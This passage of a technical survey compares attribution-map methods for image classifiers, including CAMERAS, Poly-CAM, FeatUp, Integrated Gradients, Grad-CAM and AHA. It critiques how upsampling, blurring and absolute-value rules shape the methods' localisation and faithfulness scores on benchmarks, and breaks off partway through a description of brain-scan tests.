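CAMERAS, the method of Jalwana and colleagues, obtains finer grids by enlarging the input image. It runs the network on copies of increasing size and skips any copy that changes the prediction. The largest copy is about 1,000 pixels wide, which gives a ResNet's last grid about 31 cells across, or one for every 7 pixels of the original image. The method enlarges the activations and gradients from each copy to the original image's size, averages each over the copies, multiplies the two averages and applies ReLU.

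Jalwana and colleagues tested the maps with the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring point lies on the object. The table gives the results as percentages for PASCAL VOC and COCO, two sets of photographs with labelled objects.

| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
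| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Best earlier method | 88.0 | 90.7 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.9 |

The gain is large for ResNet-50 and small or absent for VGG-16. Jalwana and colleagues attribute this to ResNet being the better classifier. A simpler explanation may be that ResNet-50 has more room for improvement, because its maps start at 7 × 7 cells and VGG-16's start at 14 × 14.

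The added detail comes from the model's responses to enlarged copies, which are different images from the original. In an enlarged photograph, each cell covers a smaller part of the object. The network may still classify it as a bird while relying more on feathers than on the outline, and the map then mixes explanations of several decisions. Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger copies can only make the map more accurate, but their proof compares each enlarged grid with a true full-size map, which the network never computes for the original image.

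They also name bilinear interpolation as the only possible outside influence on their maps, but averaging activations and gradients separately is another. Suppose a location has activation 1 and gradient 0 in one copy, and activation 0 and gradient 1 in the other. Its score, the product of the two, is 0 in both copies, but the product of the averages is ½ × ½ = 0.25.

### Detail from earlier layers

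Earlier layers have finer grids, so another approach uses them to sharpen the final map. In *Poly-cam*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2024) start with the last layer's class activation map, enlarge it to the grid of an earlier layer and multiply it by that layer's map. They repeat this until the map reaches the size of the image.

Before each multiplication, they divide the finer scores by their average within each block. For example, suppose a cell with a score of 4 becomes a block of four cells, whose scores in the earlier layer are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the new scores are 12, 4, 0 and 0, which still average 4. The last layer therefore sets a region's average score, which the earlier layer distributes within the region. Without this division, the maps concentrated on small, high-contrast features such as eyes and beaks.

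Englebert and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Layer-CAM and Zoom-CAM also combine several layers, but weight them with gradients.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Poly-CAM, best variant | 0.46 | 0.39 |
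| RISE | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Poly-CAM beats Grad-CAM on both networks. On ResNet-50 it only ties with RISE, even though RISE produces smooth maps with little fine detail. The improvement over Grad-CAM doesn't prove that each fine line in a Poly-CAM map matters to the prediction.

The lines come from the model's activations, but early layers respond to edges and textures regardless of class. Poly-CAM weights each channel by its effect on the class score, which makes the detail partly class-specific, but the pattern within each channel mostly follows the photograph. When Englebert and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from the top down, the maps quickly stopped distinguishing between classes, while other features disappeared only gradually. We would expect this if the fine detail came from lower layers that were still intact.

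Englebert and colleagues also trained a network to recognise faulty stone tiles. Score-CAM, whose maps resemble Grad-CAM's, highlighted most of a damaged tile, while Poly-CAM highlighted scratches and traces of glue. Poly-CAM's map is more useful to an inspector if the network used the scratches, but an early layer would highlight them anyway because they are sharp edges. They call visual inspection the gold standard for comparing maps, but it can't show whether the network used the scratches. Repainting individual scratches and measuring the change in the class score could test this.

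### Removing checkerboard noise

Researchers can also compute a map directly in an earlier layer. In a ResNet, the gradients there often have a checkerboard pattern, which Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) traced to convolutions with a stride of 2. Such a convolution moves its filter two pixels at a time, so it applies different weights to different pixels. For example, if a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over a plain white image this way, the gradient of its summed outputs is 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the fourth, although all the pixels are identical.

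Grabska-Barwińska had found a related problem in ResNet-50, where the maps became worse just before the network shrank its grids. VGG-16 did not have this problem. It shrinks its grids with max-pooling, which keeps the highest value in each block, and she recommended this design for networks that people need to interpret.

Herdt and colleagues tried three repairs. The first replaces each stride-2 convolution with two ordinary convolutions and bilinear downsampling between them, trained to imitate the original. The second leaves the predictions unchanged but averages four shifted copies of the gradient during backpropagation. The third also averages shifted copies during prediction. The table gives the accuracy of each model and the change in the insertion and deletion scores, averaged over ImageNet networks and hidden layers. The scores are for DeepLift, a method that compares activations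 with those for a baseline image.

| Repair | Accuracy, ResNet-34 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.29% | 76.15% | | |
| Trained replacement | 73.12% | 76.05% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Averaged gradients | 73.29% | 76.15% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Averaged predictions | 53.25% | 73.00% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

All three repairs made the maps smoother but worsened the deletion score. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies more on some pixels than on others because of its stride. If so, the checkerboard reflects how the model works, and removing it makes the map easier to read but less accurate. The trained replacement has the further problem that its maps, strictly speaking, explain the replacement rather than the original network.

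The finer layers can still be useful. On images of tumour tissue, the last layer highlighted the whole tumour, which the network's prediction already showed, while an earlier layer highlighted individual cell nuclei. The best hidden layers also beat Grad-CAM on ImageNet with ResNet-50, scoring 0.706 against 0.684 on insertion and 0.044 against 0.147 on deletion, where lower is better. However, these two scores come from different layers, each chosen as the best for its test, while Grad-CAM used only one layer. The deletion score also came from the unrepaired network, with the checkerboard pattern still present.

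As Herdt and colleagues acknowledge, overlaying such a map on the photograph also assumes that what a hidden layer extracts at one location corresponds roughly to what the image shows there. This assumption is safer in early layers, whose receptive fields are smaller.

### Detail from the photograph

*FeatUp* (2024) describes two ways to enlarge a network's feature maps, from which researchers can compute a class activation map at full size. The faster one is a filter that averages nearby cells, as bilinear upsampling does, but gives more weight to cells whose colours in the photograph resemble the pixel's. If a pixel lies halfway between two cells with scores of 1 and 0, bilinear upsampling gives it 0.5. If the pixel's colour is much closer to the first cell's, the filter might weight the cells 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the pixel a score of 0.9. The map's contours therefore follow edges in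 the photograph.

The slower version trains a small network for each image to produce one detailed feature map. The original model is run on many slightly shifted, zoomed or flipped copies of the image, and the detailed map must reproduce all the resulting coarse maps when reduced again. The shifts add information. For example, a cell whose halves have features of 1 and 0 has the same average as one whose halves have 0 and 1, but shifting the image by half a cell can distinguish them. Some of the detail therefore comes from the model, but some may come from the photograph's colours, which the small network also receives.

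The paper tests both versions on a vision transformer, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and enlarging 14 × 14 grids to 224 × 224. Besides Average Drop, it reports Average Increase, which is higher when masking the image with the map raises the classifier's confidence.

| Feature maps | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 10.69 | 4.81 |
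| Bilinear upsampling | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| Larger input image | 13.66 | 3.95 |
| FeatUp, guided filter | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, network for each image | 8.84 | 5.60 |

Enlarging the input alone gave the worst result. This contradicts the idea that a larger input always gives a better map, but it doesn't refute CAMERAS, which averages over several sizes and was built for convolutional networks.

The guided filter improves Average Drop by only 0.41 points over bilinear upsampling. Even this gain is ambiguous, because a mask that follows the outline of a dog leaves the whole dog visible, which helps the classifier whether or not the outline mattered to the original prediction. Jalwana and colleagues object to such sharpening methods in general, because information from outside the model can make a map fail a randomisation test. The guided filter would give even a random network's map contours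 that follow the photograph. Applying the filter to maps from randomised networks would show how much of the apparent precision comes from the image.

Taking edges from the photograph is less of a problem when the aim is to outline objects, because the edges are part of the desired result. *Annotation-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation for Remote-Sensing Images* (2025) adapts FeatUp to label regions in satellite and aerial images, and credits the guided filter with preserving edges and fine details. In an explanation, those edges can suggest that a boundary influenced the network when it may not have.

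### Patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into square patches, and attribution methods usually give each patch one score. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, ViT-B/16 has 14 × 14 patches and ViT-B/32 has 7 × 7, so the maps are as coarse as those of convolutional networks. Receptive fields are even harder to interpret than in convolutional networks. Attention lets patches exchange information across the whole image, so a late-layer cell may hold evidence from anywhere in it.

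Methods that remove input patches avoid this problem. TIS, for example, removes sets of patches and records how the output changes. Its scores apply to whole patches, so a mosaic accurately shows what it measured, and bilinear upsampling would only add differences it did not test.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a separate network to produce pixel-level maps for transformers. Their method, AHA, optimises the deletion and insertion scores directly, much as Møller and colleagues did for other classifiers. An optional refinement adds three training steps on the image being explained. The table gives the results for the predicted class on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

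| Method | ViT-B/16 deletion | ViT-B/16 insertion | ViT-B/32 deletion | ViT-B/32 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2858 | 0.4982 | 0.2337 | 0.5294 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.1702 | 0.6094 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.1471 | 0.5649 |
| AHA, refined | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.1261 | 0.6080 |

Without refinement, AHA does better than TIS on deletion but worse on insertion, where a higher score is better. Its lead on deletion is 0.004 with 16-pixel patches and 0.023 with 32-pixel patches, which suggests that finer maps help more when the patches are large. Even after refinement, TIS stays slightly ahead on insertion for ViT-B/32. Blocky maps can therefore compete with pixel-level ones, even when the pixel-level method was trained on the deletion and insertion scores.

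Schinagl and colleagues credit AHA's results to how closely its maps align with the image. Much of that alignment probably comes from DINOv3, a separate vision model that forms the fixed part of their explaining network. During training, AHA averages its scores over squares 8 to 32 pixels wide before testing them on the classifier. Randomly varying the squares' size and position gives some information about smaller areas, but AHA never tests a single pixel separately. When an AHA map follows the outline of an antelope's head to the pixel, the classifier's responses confirm that the region matters, but the exact outline owes more to DINOv3's representation of the photograph.

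## Smoothing fine pixel maps: how Integrated Gradients came to match Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map looks smooth because it is enlarged from a coarse grid. Integrated Gradients gives every pixel its own score, and its maps often look like noise. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) found in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that blurring these maps could raise their localisation score above Grad-CAM's. They extended the work to deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) and got the same result.

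### Four photographs in a grid

Tests based on object boxes assume that a classifier uses only the object, but it may also use the background. The grid pointing game avoids this problem by treating a whole photograph as the object. The experimenter arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, computes an attribution map for one of the classes and measures

L = positive attribution on the right photograph / positive attribution on the whole grid

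A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads positive attribution evenly scores 0.25. *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021) used the same measure on 3 × 3 grids, where an evenly spread map scores 1/9.

Rao and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so each photograph should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. They made 500 grids of 448 × 448 pixels and computed a map for each of the four classes in every grid, which gave 2,000 maps per method.

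The formula ignores negative scores, which is equivalent to applying a ReLU to the attribution map. Rao and colleagues also took absolute values for the plain gradient and Guided Backprop, but kept the signs for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input.

A low score doesn't prove a map is wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may find evidence for one breed in the photograph of the other, and a correct map would show it. Rao and colleagues therefore built DiFull, a disconnected version of the test. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classifier, so the other photographs can't affect its output. Any attribution outside the correct cell is then an error. Two opposite corners show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight every object of a class whether or not it influenced the output.

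Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were almost perfect on the disconnected grid, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It multiplies each feature map by one averaged gradient, which lets it highlight parts of an image the network can't use.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually apply Integrated Gradients to the pixels and Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. This makes Grad-CAM's task easier, because it explains only how the classifier uses features the network has already extracted.

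To compare the methods fairly, Rao and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer. They treated everything before that layer as preprocessing and used each method to explain how the rest of the network responds to the layer's activations. They did this at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and enlarged the coarser maps by bilinear interpolation.

Integrated Gradients placed positive attribution almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it when applied at the input, but it localised about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM did poorly except near the last layer. This pattern held for all seven convolutional networks tested. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from the layer at which researchers apply it.

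However, the methods do not always score equally well at the last layer. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Grad-CAM had the highest grid score at that layer on every network except the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

### What blurring changed

Gaussian smoothing replaces each score with an average of the scores around it, weighted by a bell curve. Rao and colleagues used square kernels K pixels wide with a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG19, the localisation score of Integrated Gradients rose with kernel size. At K = 257, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the whole network.

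They also checked whether the two methods did well on the same images. The table gives the Spearman correlation between Grad-CAM's localisation scores and those of the blurred maps.

| Network and blurred method | No blur | K = 17 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| VGG11, Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
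| ResNet-152, Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| VGG19, gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152, gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

For Integrated Gradients on VGG19, the correlation with Grad-CAM rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.78 at 129 pixels, then falls to 0.72 at 257 pixels, where Integrated Gradients beats Grad-CAM. The final gain in localisation therefore can't come from closer agreement with Grad-CAM. The correlation also compares scores rather than maps, so two quite different maps could both score 0.6 on the same grid.

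Blurring slightly lowered the scores on the disconnected grid, because it spreads attribution across the borders between photographs. Suppose a perfect map spreads its attribution evenly over the correct photograph, which is 224 pixels wide. Blurring with a 257-pixel kernel would move about a fifth of it into the other photographs and lower the score from 1 to about 0.8. The loss is smaller when the attribution is near the middle of the photograph. On the ordinary grid, negative scores in the other photographs can cancel some of the attribution that spreads into them, but on the disconnected grid those scores are all 0.

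### Why opposite signs cancel

Suppose a wrong photograph, A, has the pixel scores +5, −4, +5 and −4, and the right photograph, B, has +2, +1, +2 and +1. The test adds up only the positive scores, so A's total is 10 and B's is 6. Averaging within each photograph gives every pixel of A a score of 0.5 and every pixel of B a score of 1.5, so A's total falls to 2 and B's stays at 6.

| Steps before the test | Positive total of A | Positive total of B | B's share |
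|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| ReLU, then average | 10 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Absolute value, then average | 18 | 6 | 0.25 |

Averaging doesn't change a photograph's total. It helps B only because A's positive and negative scores cancel. If the map has no negative scores, a blur can only move attribution, partly across the borders. The improvement in the grid test therefore depends on keeping the signs until after the blur. Taking absolute values before blurring favours A even more than leaving the map unchanged.

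Edge detection is one source of such alternating signs. Suppose a filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, and their values are 9 and 8. Gradient × input gives them scores of 9 and −8, although the filter's output is only 1. In a photograph with thousands of such pairs, the positive scores can add up to a large total even when the pairs together add almost nothing to the class score.

Rao and colleagues show this effect in an image of a dog and a wolf. The original gradient × input map highlights both animals, but after blurring with a 129-pixel kernel, only the dog has positive scores. On average across all the grids, positive scores also concentrate on the correct photograph and negative scores on the others.

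### Networks with batch normalisation

Smoothing did not reliably improve gradient × input on the ResNets. Unlike VGG19, these networks use batch normalisation, so Rao and colleagues also tested a version of VGG19 with it. Larger smoothing kernels did not consistently improve the results there either, which is good evidence that batch normalisation is responsible rather than some other feature of ResNets.

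They explain that batch normalisation centres a layer's inputs around zero, which makes their signs almost random. An input's sign determines whether its product with a given weight is positive or negative. The information about whether a feature supports the class then moves into the biases, which gradient × input leaves out.

Suppose a feature has a value of 2, its average is 5 and its weight in the next layer is −3. After centring, it adds −3 × (2 − 5) = 9 to the class score. Gradient × input gives it −3 × 2 = −6 and leaves out the remaining 15, which belongs to the bias and can't be restored by blurring.

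This explanation seems incomplete, because Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 would also give −6 in this example, yet smoothing does help it on ResNets. The difference may be that a large bias can make the total of gradient × input badly wrong, while completeness ensures that the total of Integrated Gradients equals the true change in output. In the earlier example, max(0, x − 10) at x = 10.01, gradient × input gives 10.01, while Integrated Gradients gives the true change of 0.01. Since a blur estimates local totals, it can cancel noise but can't correct a wrong total. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the biases from batch normalisation are often especially large, which fits this account.

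### What the network used, or what the test rewards

Rao and colleagues argue that smoothing reveals a real property of the network. The gradient × input scores of a ReLU network add up to its output, apart from the contribution of the biases. If the network responds mainly to small areas, the sum of the scores within one such area gives that area's contribution to the output. A Gaussian blur computes a similar, weighted sum around every pixel.

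Kim, Koo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 32 pixels for a pixel's influence in VGG-16, which allows a rough check of the argument. A 129-pixel kernel has almost the same standard deviation, and Integrated Gradients agrees best with Grad-CAM at this size on both VGG19 and VGG11. But gradient × input, the method the argument is about, agrees best on both networks with a 65-pixel kernel, whose standard deviation is only half as large. The argument may explain why a moderate blur brings the two methods' scores closer together, but this check only partly supports it.

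It is even less clear that the argument explains the further gain at 257 pixels. The grid test depends only on how much positive attribution each photograph has, so a blur about as wide as a photograph suits the test regardless of how the network works. But VGG's classifier also works on a window the size of one photograph, so either the test or the network could explain the gain. Grids of smaller photographs could separate the two explanations, provided that the network still recognised the photographs. If the best kernel shrank with them, the test would be the more likely explanation.

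A wide blur also removes most of the detail that distinguishes a pixel-level map from Grad-CAM. If a dog's ears count for the class and its collar, 50 pixels away, counts against it, a 257-pixel kernel merges the two into one net score. Neither grid test would detect this loss, because the results don't depend on where the scores lie within a photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge whether the scores inside the right cell are correct.

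A good grid score doesn't guarantee a faithful map either. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the best localisation in the 2023 study when it followed only positive contributions. Rao and colleagues then added two neurons that collected the activations of the disconnected photographs, one with a positive and one with a negative sign. The two cancelled in the next layer, so the network's output didn't change. LRP followed only the positive neuron and moved nearly all the attribution to photographs that could not affect the output. This is the same mistake as counting A's positive scores before its negative scores have cancelled them.

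### How a blur differs from SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad also averages scores, but across noisy copies of the image rather than across neighbouring pixels. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that it estimates a convolution of the gradient over nearby inputs. If one pixel scores +5 and its neighbour −4 in every noisy copy, SmoothGrad leaves both scores unchanged, while a blur combines them.

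Rao and colleagues compared a 129-pixel blur with SmoothGrad on VGG11 and ResNet18, for both Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. For SmoothGrad, they used 15 noisy copies and the best noise level between 1 and 30 per cent. The blur localised better in every case except gradient × input on ResNet18, which has batch normalisation. It also takes much less computation, since it needs only one map.

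However, the two methods remove different amounts of noise. If the noise is independent, SmoothGrad's averaging of 15 copies reduces it by a factor of about 4. A 129-pixel Gaussian kernel averages the equivalent of about 11,000 pixels, which reduces it by a factor of about 100. SmoothGrad also preserves differences between neighbouring pixels, but this doesn't raise its score on the grid test. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a blur is better for finding the right photograph, but not that it gives a better pixel-level explanation.

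### Filtering the gradient

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) smoothed the gradient before computing the map. Their method, FORGrad, splits the gradient into patterns of different fineness and removes those finer than a cut-off. They tested it with a ResNet50 on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, measuring the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

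| Method | Original | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not applied |
| RISE | 0.41 | not applied |

Integrated Gradients thus matched Grad-CAM on a test that doesn't involve a grid. But Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off for each method and network to maximise the same score, although on separate images. Grad-CAM had no comparable tuning.

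The gains were also less consistent on other measures. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.39 to 0.38 on μFidelity, which sets random groups of pixels to a baseline and compares the drop in the class score with the pixels' attribution. Muzellec and colleagues object that μFidelity favours fine detail, since even random maps score higher when they are finer. Integrated Gradients also became slightly less stable when noise was added to the image, although most other methods became more stable.

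Some of the fine detail is probably an artefact of max-pooling. During backpropagation, max-pooling sends the whole gradient for a block to the position that had the highest value. For a block of four cells, a gradient of 4 becomes 4, 0, 0 and 0, while average pooling would give 1, 1, 1 and 1. Muzellec and colleagues found the resulting patterns in untrained networks too, and reduced them by replacing max-pooling with average pooling. This complicates Grabska-Barwińska's advice to prefer max-pooling in networks that people need to interpret. The filter helped vision transformers less, perhaps because their gradients have a different kind of noise.

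Muzellec and colleagues also found that filtered gradients predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original gradients did. This supports the filter more directly than the insertion and deletion scores, because they did not choose the cut-off to improve this prediction.

The best amount of smoothing differed greatly between the two kinds of test. In one gradient × input example, FORGrad's best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which keeps much finer patterns than the smoothing in the grid experiments. A 257-pixel Gaussian kernel, as used there, halves the strength of even a pattern that repeats every 340 pixels. The networks and methods differ, but the contrast suggests that finding the right photograph in a grid requires a much heavier blur than ranking pixels does.

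*FAME* (2026), a method for image classification and face recognition, shows the same trade-off on one face. A moderate blur brought out the nose, mouth and cheek contours, while a large blur highlighted almost the whole face.

### Later tests of localisation

Researchers still use the grid test, for example in *How to Probe* (2025), but later work has mostly studied other forms of smoothing. *DAVE* (2026) applied the test to vision transformers, which Rao and colleagues had left for future work. DAVE can smooth over inputs, as SmoothGrad does, by averaging over shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image. It scored 60.19 per cent on ViT-B/16, 1.79 points more than the next-best method.

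*Playing the Network Backward* instead averaged all maps over squares of 16 × 16 pixels to give them the same level of detail, then ran the ordinary pointing game. On VGG-16, Integrated Gradients rose from 0.770 to 0.860, but Grad-CAM still scored higher, rising from 0.830 to 0.920.

Most of this rise may come from larger squares touching the object more easily, rather than from less noise. The test counts a hit if any part of the highest-scoring square touches the object, and Grad-CAM gained as much as Integrated Gradients even though its maps were already smooth. The study also uses absolute values in its localisation tests. If it took them before averaging, positive and negative values could not cancel, and Integrated Gradients would not have had the main benefit that Rao and colleagues found.

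*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compared two variants of Integrated Gradients. Blur-IG smooths the image, starting from a blurred version and gradually restoring the detail. Reveal-IG smooths the network's predictions by averaging them over a range of images that narrows towards the original. Blur-IG did best on insertion and deletion when the test ranked pixels by the magnitude of their scores. Reveal-IG gained most when the test used the signs of the scores, either by ranking positive evidence or by comparing the signed sum of the scores with the change in the output.

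## One post-processing rule for every method: recent vision and brain-scan benchmarks

Some benchmarks compare a dozen attribution methods at once, including some that produce signed scores and some that don't. Researchers often process every map by the same rule so that no method gets special treatment, but the rule they choose can still affect each method differently.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

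Nishankar and colleagues tested whether rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks also hold for vision transformers. They ran 13 methods on eight networks, including the convolutional ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B/16 and several newer designs that need less computation for attention. They used each method to explain the predicted class for the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. Two attention-based methods worked only on ViT-B/16.

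Their rule is to take absolute values and then apply min-max normalisation. They argue that the methods' scores differ greatly in scale and that only some methods produce negative scores, and that the rule removes these differences so that the metrics assess only the spatial pattern.

The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks. For example, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's box in 93 per cent of images on ViT-B/16 but only 55 per cent on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a simplified form of attention.

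Because the boxes are large, a random pixel would also fall inside them about 60 per cent of the time. For the gradient and CAM methods, Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured what fraction of the map's total lies within the object's outline. A random map would score 0.18.

| Method | Scores before the rule | Peak in box, ResNet-50 | Share in outline, ResNet-50 | Peak in box, ViT-B/16 | Share in outline, ViT-B/16 |
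|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | already absolute | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | signed | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | signed | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| VarGrad | never negative | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | never negative | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Under the stricter measure, VarGrad ties with or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

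### The same rule, but different treatment

Suppose Grad-CAM and a signed method both compute scores of 6 and 2 for two cells on the object, and 1, 0 and −4 for three cells in the background. Grad-CAM's ReLU changes the −4 to 0 before the benchmark receives the map, so the object's share of the total is 8/9, or 0.89. The benchmark takes absolute values, which changes the signed method's −4 to 4 and lowers the object's share to 8/13, or 0.62.

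The benchmark therefore compares ReLU maps from Grad-CAM with absolute maps from the signed methods. This can hurt Grad-CAM as well as help it. If the strongly negative cell were on the object, taking the absolute value would count it in the signed method's favour, while Grad-CAM's ReLU would set it to zero.

Researchers could treat the methods more equally by setting negative scores to zero in every map, which suits a test of what supports the class. To test what influences the output in either direction, they could instead remove Grad-CAM's ReLU before taking absolute values, as the BackX team did when it compared signs.

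Signs matter even more for faithfulness correlation, another of the benchmark's metrics. It alters random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the sum of each set's attributions. Suppose that removing only the first of three pixels lowers the score by 3, removing only the second raises it by 3, and removing only the third lowers it by 1. A signed method that gives these pixels attributions of 3, −3 and 1 has a correlation of 1, but taking absolute values changes the correlation to −0.19.

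In the benchmark, this metric was close to zero for every method. The absolute value can't be the main reason, because Grad-CAM also scored near zero and the absolute value doesn't change its maps. The test used only 20 random sets per image. The scores for individual images look like chance, because they varied by 0.22 to 0.25, and correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23.

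A related metric, the faithfulness estimate, separated the methods somewhat better. On ResNet-50, the four lowest-scoring methods were gradient × input (−0.001), LIME (0.015), GradientSHAP (0.034) and Integrated Gradients (0.035), all of which produce signed evidence. Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.229. We would expect this if taking absolute values had removed useful information. But on PVT-v2, a transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 0.213 and Grad-CAM −0.005, so the rule can't explain the order by itself. Running the same tests with the signs kept would show how much it contributes.

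### Scores that don't fit the stated scaling

After absolute values are taken, the lowest score in a pixel-level map is usually close to zero, so min-max normalisation changes little besides the scale. It should matter much more for RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the class score and so gives every pixel a sizeable value.

The benchmark uses a coefficient similar to the Gini index to measure how concentrated a map is. The index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when one pixel has the entire score. For example, three pixels with scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a Gini index of 0.04. Min-max normalisation turns the scores into 0, 0.5 and 1, which raises the index to 0.44. The reported averages for RISE are only 0.02 to 0.04 on all eight networks, which fits raw maps much better than normalised ones.

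The results of the stability test raise the same doubt. This test changes the image slightly and measures how much the map changes. Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can be at most 224 apart in Euclidean distance. Dividing by the length of the original map can't raise this limit, because a normalised map has at least one pixel with a value of 1, so its length is at least 1. Yet when Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the worst result for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was 523 on ViT-B/16 and about 23,000 on EfficientViT-B1.

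The normalisation therefore probably wasn't applied for every metric. A stability test computes new maps for the altered images, and those maps may not have been normalised. If so, the test also counts changes in magnitude that the normalisation was supposed to remove. A map whose scores all doubled would look unstable even though its spatial pattern hadn't changed.

Using the same post-processing rule for every method also leaves other differences in place. Grad-CAM's average instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main test and 0.27 in the repeat, which used different software and a different target layer. LIME has the most concentrated maps, but Nishankar and colleagues warn that methods with coarse maps can score high on concentration only because of their resolution. Their gallery of example maps uses a shared percentile scale instead of the min-max normalisation described for the metrics,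 so readers see a different version of the maps.

### Signed maps from a two-player game

The localisation tests in *Playing the Network Backward* average all maps over the same squares and also use absolute values, although the theory behind the study's methods separates positive from negative contributions.

The theory describes the backward pass as a game between two players, whose moves trace paths from the network's output to its input. The turn passes to the other player whenever a path crosses a negative weight. A pixel's gradient is the total weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn, minus the total for the other player. If the totals are 3 and 7, the gradient is −4 and its absolute value is 4.

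The same framework covers a family of LRP rules whose settings α and β weight positive and negative contributions. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs, with no bias.

| Setting | First input | Second input | Third input | Third input's share after absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1/3 |

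Taking absolute values changes nothing in the first row, but in the second row it makes the input that opposed the neuron's activation account for a third of the total. The same post-processing rule can therefore affect two versions of one method differently.

One of the study's new LRP versions localised best on ViT-B/16. With settings selected for localisation, it scored 0.711, compared with 0.624 when the researchers used ordinary gradients through the attention blocks. The method has several adjustable settings, including one that concentrates relevance on the strongest paths. Even when all the maps are post-processed in the same way, these settings give it more opportunities to fit a localisation test than gradient × input, which has none.

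### Brain scans with a known answer

*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* created prediction tasks in which the useful information comes from a known part of the brain, rather than relying on object outlines. It used about 45,000 scans from UK Biobank, a large health study.

One task was to predict the volume of the caudate nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The raw volume is related to the size of other structures, so a network could estimate it without looking at the caudate. The researchers therefore identified the main patterns shared by other brain measurements and subtracted the part of the volume that these patterns predicted. A network explained 88 per cent of the variance in what remained, but only 3 per cent when the caudate was blanked out of the scans. Attribution to other parts of the brain is therefore probably a mistake, although the researchers acknowledge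 that the network may need other regions for comparison.

They processed each map in four steps:

1. They took absolute values, because a region is relevant whether it raises or lowers the predicted volume.
2. They smoothed the map with a Gaussian filter 4 mm wide at half its maximum height, to reduce the penalty for scores just outside the correct region.
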